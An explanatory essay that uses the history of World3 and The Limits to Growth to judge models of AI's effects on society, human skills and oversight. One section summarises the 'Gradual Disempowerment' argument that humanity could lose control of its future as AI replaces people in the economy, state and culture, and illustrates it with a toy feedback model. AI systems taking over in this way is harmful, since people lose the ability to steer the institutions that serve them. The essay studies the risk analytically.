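World3 covers 1900 to 2100 in about 150 equations. *Computation and the Human Predicament* (American Scientist, 2012) explains that only 12 of these equations update stocks, such as population, farmland and industrial capital, and 21 set flows. The rest carry information, for instance from spending on health services to life expectancy. The model also needs more than 400 constants, table entries and starting values.

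Two reinforcing loops drive growth in the model: more people have more children, and more industrial output lets industry build more factories. Balancing loops work against them. Industry uses up a fixed stock of minerals and fuels, while pollution and food shortages raise the death rate. These effects arrive late, so population and industry grow past the level that the world can support and then collapse.

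In the standard run, which assumes no major change in how the world develops, resources run out by the middle of this century, and industry, food and population fall steeply. Doubling the resources only postpones the collapse by a few decades, because the extra industry produces more pollution. To avoid collapse, Meadows and her colleagues had to stop both population and industrial capital from growing in the model, and add technologies such as recycling.

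### Scenarios that people read as forecasts

Meadows and colleagues warned that their graphs showed tendencies, not exact predictions. *New Truths Begin as Heresies* (Lane, 2019) insists that their work did not forecast anything, but accepts that people easily mistake such insights for forecasts.

The book encouraged the mistake by also stating that, without major changes, growth in population and industry "will certainly stop within the next century, at the latest". According to *Limits to Growth Revisited* (Hecox, 1976), the publisher hired a public relations firm and launched the book before 250 guests at the Smithsonian Institution. The full technical report came out more than two years after the book. *World Dynamics* had reached essentially the same conclusions with much less publicity, and few people outside the scientific journals noticed.

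### Nordhaus, the Sussex group and technical progress

The economist William Nordhaus reviewed *World Dynamics* in "Measurement Without Data" (1973). He complained that an inaccurate model might be no better than people's mental models and would add only "a spurious and misleading precision" (quoted in MacNeil, 2025, *Modelling innovation as toxic (techno-economic) positivity*). Forrester and two colleagues replied that Nordhaus had misread parts of the model. Lane agrees with them, but the data were still missing. Allen also concluded that Forrester and Meadows generally overstated the case for their model (*On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World*, 1975).

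Researchers at the University of Sussex added continuous technical progress throughout World3, which postponed the collapse indefinitely. The original model already included some improvements, such as better farming and the discovery of new resources. Others, including recycling and pollution control, were single steps that the user could switch on in a chosen year.

The MIT team replied that exponential growth is naturally possible if one assumes "exponential technologies". They also objected that the Sussex group treated progress as free and purely beneficial.

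To see why this assumption matters, suppose output grows by 3% a year and depends on a resource that would last 100 years at today's rate of use.

| Supply at today's rate of use | Resource needed per unit of output | Runs out after |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | constant | 46 years |
| 200 years | constant | 65 years |
| 100 years | falls 1% a year | 55 years |
| 100 years | falls 2% a year | 69 years |
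| 100 years | falls 3% a year | 100 years |
| 100 years | falls 4% a year | never |

Doubling the supply delays the limit by only 19 years, which illustrates the book's point about exponential growth, but a steady 4% improvement removes the limit altogether, as the Sussex group pointed out. Whether anyone can keep up such an improvement for a century depends on technology and can't be determined from the equations.

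Nordhaus (1992), in *Lethal Model 2*, reached a similar conclusion using a simple growth model. Without technical progress, income per person falls by about 0.3% a year as the population grows and resources dwindle. Progress of 0.25% a year is enough to stop the decline, and developed countries had historically managed 1% to 2%. However, he assumed that labour and capital can replace scarce resources. If they can't, and technology doesn't help, decline is unavoidable, so he considered the dispute an empirical one.

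### What a match with data proves

In 2008 and 2012, Graham Turner found that the standard run fitted the data better than the other scenarios he tested (Nebel, *Recalibration of limits to growth*, 2023). Gaya Herrington's *Update to limits to growth* (2021) compared data with four scenarios from a later version of World3 and found that two scenarios other than the standard run fitted best. One has twice the resources and ends in a collapse caused by pollution, while the other has rapid technical progress and ends in a milder decline. The scenarios diverge mostly after 2020, so it was not yet possible to tell from the data which was more accurate.

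In the resource example, output grows by exactly 3% a year in every row for the first 46 years. Output data alone from those years would fit all six rows perfectly, and would fit a simple extrapolation of the trend just as well. Decades of agreement between a model and such data are therefore weak evidence for a predicted collapse that hasn't started.

Nebel's recalibration adjusted World3's settings to fit newer data. The recalibrated model still projected a collapse, though most variables peaked higher and a few years later, so the collapse doesn't depend on the original settings. The recalibration didn't change the structure of the equations, so it can't show that they are right. Nordhaus had made the same objection to the earlier sensitivity tests, none of which allowed for continuing technical progress.

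The turning points are a much better test of the model. An article on Resilience, a sustainability website, dates the standard run's decline in industrial output to the mid-2020s and its decline in population to the mid-2030s. In the baseline scenario of the 1992 edition, as Nordhaus describes it, food production per person peaks in 1994 and falls by 40% over the next three decades, but in reality it rose. Data cannot disprove the model if modellers postpone a turning point each time it fails to appear.

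### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes the best-known claim about AI that resembles *The Limits to Growth*. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Employers need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture needs people to create and spread it. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. Humanity could permanently lose control of its future this way without any AI seizing power.

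The argument relies heavily on links between institutions. Companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to influence governments, for example, and governments that no longer need taxpayers can ignore objections. A model could make this precise. Suppose people lose one point of influence over the economy, and each point they lose over one institution makes them lose k points over each of the others. The table shows how much economic influence they eventually lose.

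| k | Economy and state only | Economy, state and culture |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.10 | 1.35 |
| 0.4 | 1.19 | 2.14 |
| 0.45 | 1.25 | 3.79 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | no limit |

When k is 0.5, an analyst who studied only the economy and the state would conclude that the initial loss grows by a third and then stops growing, but if culture is included, the loss keeps growing indefinitely. The three institutions may therefore be unsafe together even if every pair looks safe.

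These numbers are invented, and nobody has a unit for cultural influence. A modeller could start with something easier to measure, such as the share of tax revenue that comes from wages. Governments that rely on oil revenue offer a rough comparison, though AI, unlike oil, could also do a civil servant's job. The model would also need balancing loops, since voters who notice that they are losing influence may use what they have left to get it back.

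*Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) formalises a narrower claim about knowledge. In its model, people who rely on AI lose cognitive ability and produce worse material, and AI trained on that material gets worse too. The paper reports a critical level of reliance beyond which the system degenerates.

Their equations don't contain such a threshold. If reliance is u, learning and loss are equally strong, and there is no outside help, human ability settles at (1 − u)/u. That is 4 when u is 0.2, 1.5 when it is 0.4 and 0.67 when it is 0.6. Data quality and AI capability also decline smoothly as reliance rises, and the equilibrium is stable at every level of reliance above zero. The reported threshold is where the data quality curve bends most. Reliance is also fixed in each run, so losing ability never leads people to rely on AI more. Wu and colleagues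 describe the model as conceptual and not quantitatively validated.

### Decisions a model could inform

A model can be useful without describing the whole world. For example, it can help an employer or regulator decide how much work people should have to do without AI. To keep her skill at half its maximum, a person must do 50% of her work herself in the first worked example, about 54% at the main settings of *The enrichment paradox* and 67% at Huang and Vishnoi's default settings. The 20% rule from *The enrichment paradox* is well below all three figures.

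But these models treat every task as equally good practice. A pilot can face more emergencies in an afternoon in a simulator than in years of flying, so well-chosen practice might take far fewer hours.

Such models are more straightforward to use for planning how many reviewers to train, because the arithmetic depends on fewer disputed assumptions. Suppose an organisation will need 20% more reviewers each year and training takes three years. For every 100 reviewers it has now, it will need 173 in three years, so it should already have 73 in training, plus replacements for those who will leave. An organisation that waits for a backlog before it hires will be short of reviewers for at least three years.

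Delays also determine when to act. Suppose reviewers must score at least 60 on a test without AI, and 18 months pass between the first sign of trouble and any benefit from new training. The organisation should act when the average score reaches

60 + 18 × (points lost per month)

That level is 69 if scores fall by half a point a month and 96 if they fall by two points a month, in which case the organisation would have to start almost immediately. Measuring how fast scores fall is therefore much more useful than debating whether the minimum should be 60 or 62.

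Choosing what to monitor is hard because the easiest data to collect may not be the most useful. *Groping in the dark* (Meadows, Richardson and Bruckmann, 1982) retells the story of a man who loses his key at home but searches for it outside, where the light is better. Usage logs are easy to collect, but finding out what people can do without AI takes tests, and a regulator that wants the results will probably have to mandate the tests.

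### What the models leave out

Most delegation models hold AI capability fixed while people's skill adjusts. However, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

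In the first worked example, skill takes about seven months to move halfway to its equilibrium. If people delegate more every few months because the AI has improved, the equilibrium shifts before their skill reaches it. Evidence also goes out of date quickly, since an 18-month trial would cover tools that people had stopped using. Leaving out technical progress made World3's projections more pessimistic. It could make a delegation model's projections more or less pessimistic, because better AI encourages people to delegate more but also makes fewer mistakes.

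Marie Jahoda, who chaired the Sussex project, objected that World3 left out the ways societies deliberately adapt. Hecox replied that such critics hadn't explained why societies would notice slow-moving problems in time. The accounting firm took seven years to notice its problem, which supports Hecox's point. A modeller can represent both views by including an institutional response and varying its delay.

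Effective oversight may also stop depending mainly on human skill. Suppose software catches 99% of 10,000 errors, leaving 100 for a human reviewer. A skilled reviewer who catches 80% of those lets 20 errors through, while an unskilled one who catches 20% lets 80 through. The reviewer's skill still makes a fourfold difference, but the software matters far more. If it caught only 90% of the errors, even the skilled reviewer would let 200 through. A model that tracked only the reviewer's skill would omit the software's effect. The most important skills might then be those of the few people who can test the software.

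Averages across a society would hide skill loss among the few people who have a critical skill. World3 has the same weakness, because it combines everything from coal to diamonds into one generic resource. Suppose a power company has 10,000 employees, 20 of whom can restart the grid by hand. If those 20 fall from a skill of 0.9 to 0.3, the company's average falls by only 0.0012. Modeling those 20 separately would be more useful than improving the model of the whole company.

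Publishing a forecast can change the outcome. A forecast that programming skills will vanish might persuade students not to learn programming, which would help it come true. It might instead persuade employers to pay for training, much as people stayed at home when COVID-19 deaths rose. Jahoda worried that *The Limits to Growth* would paralyse decision-makers and that her own group's criticism would make them complacent. A forecaster can reduce the problem by publishing forecasts for several policies, though the history of World3 suggests that readers will remember the most alarming graph.

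### The case for using models anyway

A manager who rejects all these models still has to decide how much her staff may delegate to AI. If she expects them to regain their old skills when needed, she is assuming that relearning is fast. If she expects mistakes to keep them alert, she is assuming a balancing loop. Meadows, Richardson and Bruckmann call such beliefs mental models and argue that every decision rests on one, so the practical question is which model suits the decision.

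Mental models have some advantages over computer models. They are quick and cheap, and they hold a great deal of knowledge about people's motives and values. Computer models can keep track of many more variables and correctly compute the consequences of their assumptions, however bad those are. Writing the assumptions down also lets other people criticize them. The Sussex group needed World3's technical reports to show that technical progress was decisive. Even Nordhaus, in an interview published in Spanish as *Debate sobre el crecimiento*, credited the MIT team with making explicit and quantitative what people had grasped only as an impression.

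There were seven global models by 1982, and some modellers had built theirs to refute the others. The modellers agreed that nobody should expect precise predictions from computer models of social systems. They also agreed that their models were worst at representing social and political forces, which they expected to matter most.

Climate models show what a better model requires. American Scientist contrasts the dozen or so people who built World3 in a year or two with the hundreds who have worked on climate models for decades, using careful measurements and well-understood physics. Small teams build delegation models with little data, and no law of physics governs how much work people hand over to AI. For now, planners can rely on these models to expose a hidden assumption or compare two training policies, but not to predict the year in which a profession will lose its skills.

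AI will make such models much easier to produce. Schoenberg and colleagues tested 11 language models on turning written descriptions of causes into diagrams and following users' instructions, and the best scored 92.9%. The tests did not check whether the descriptions were true. The researchers warn that automation could leave fewer people doing the thinking that goes into a model. A planning team could guard against this by drawing its own diagram before asking for the AI's, then debating every arrow on which the two differ.
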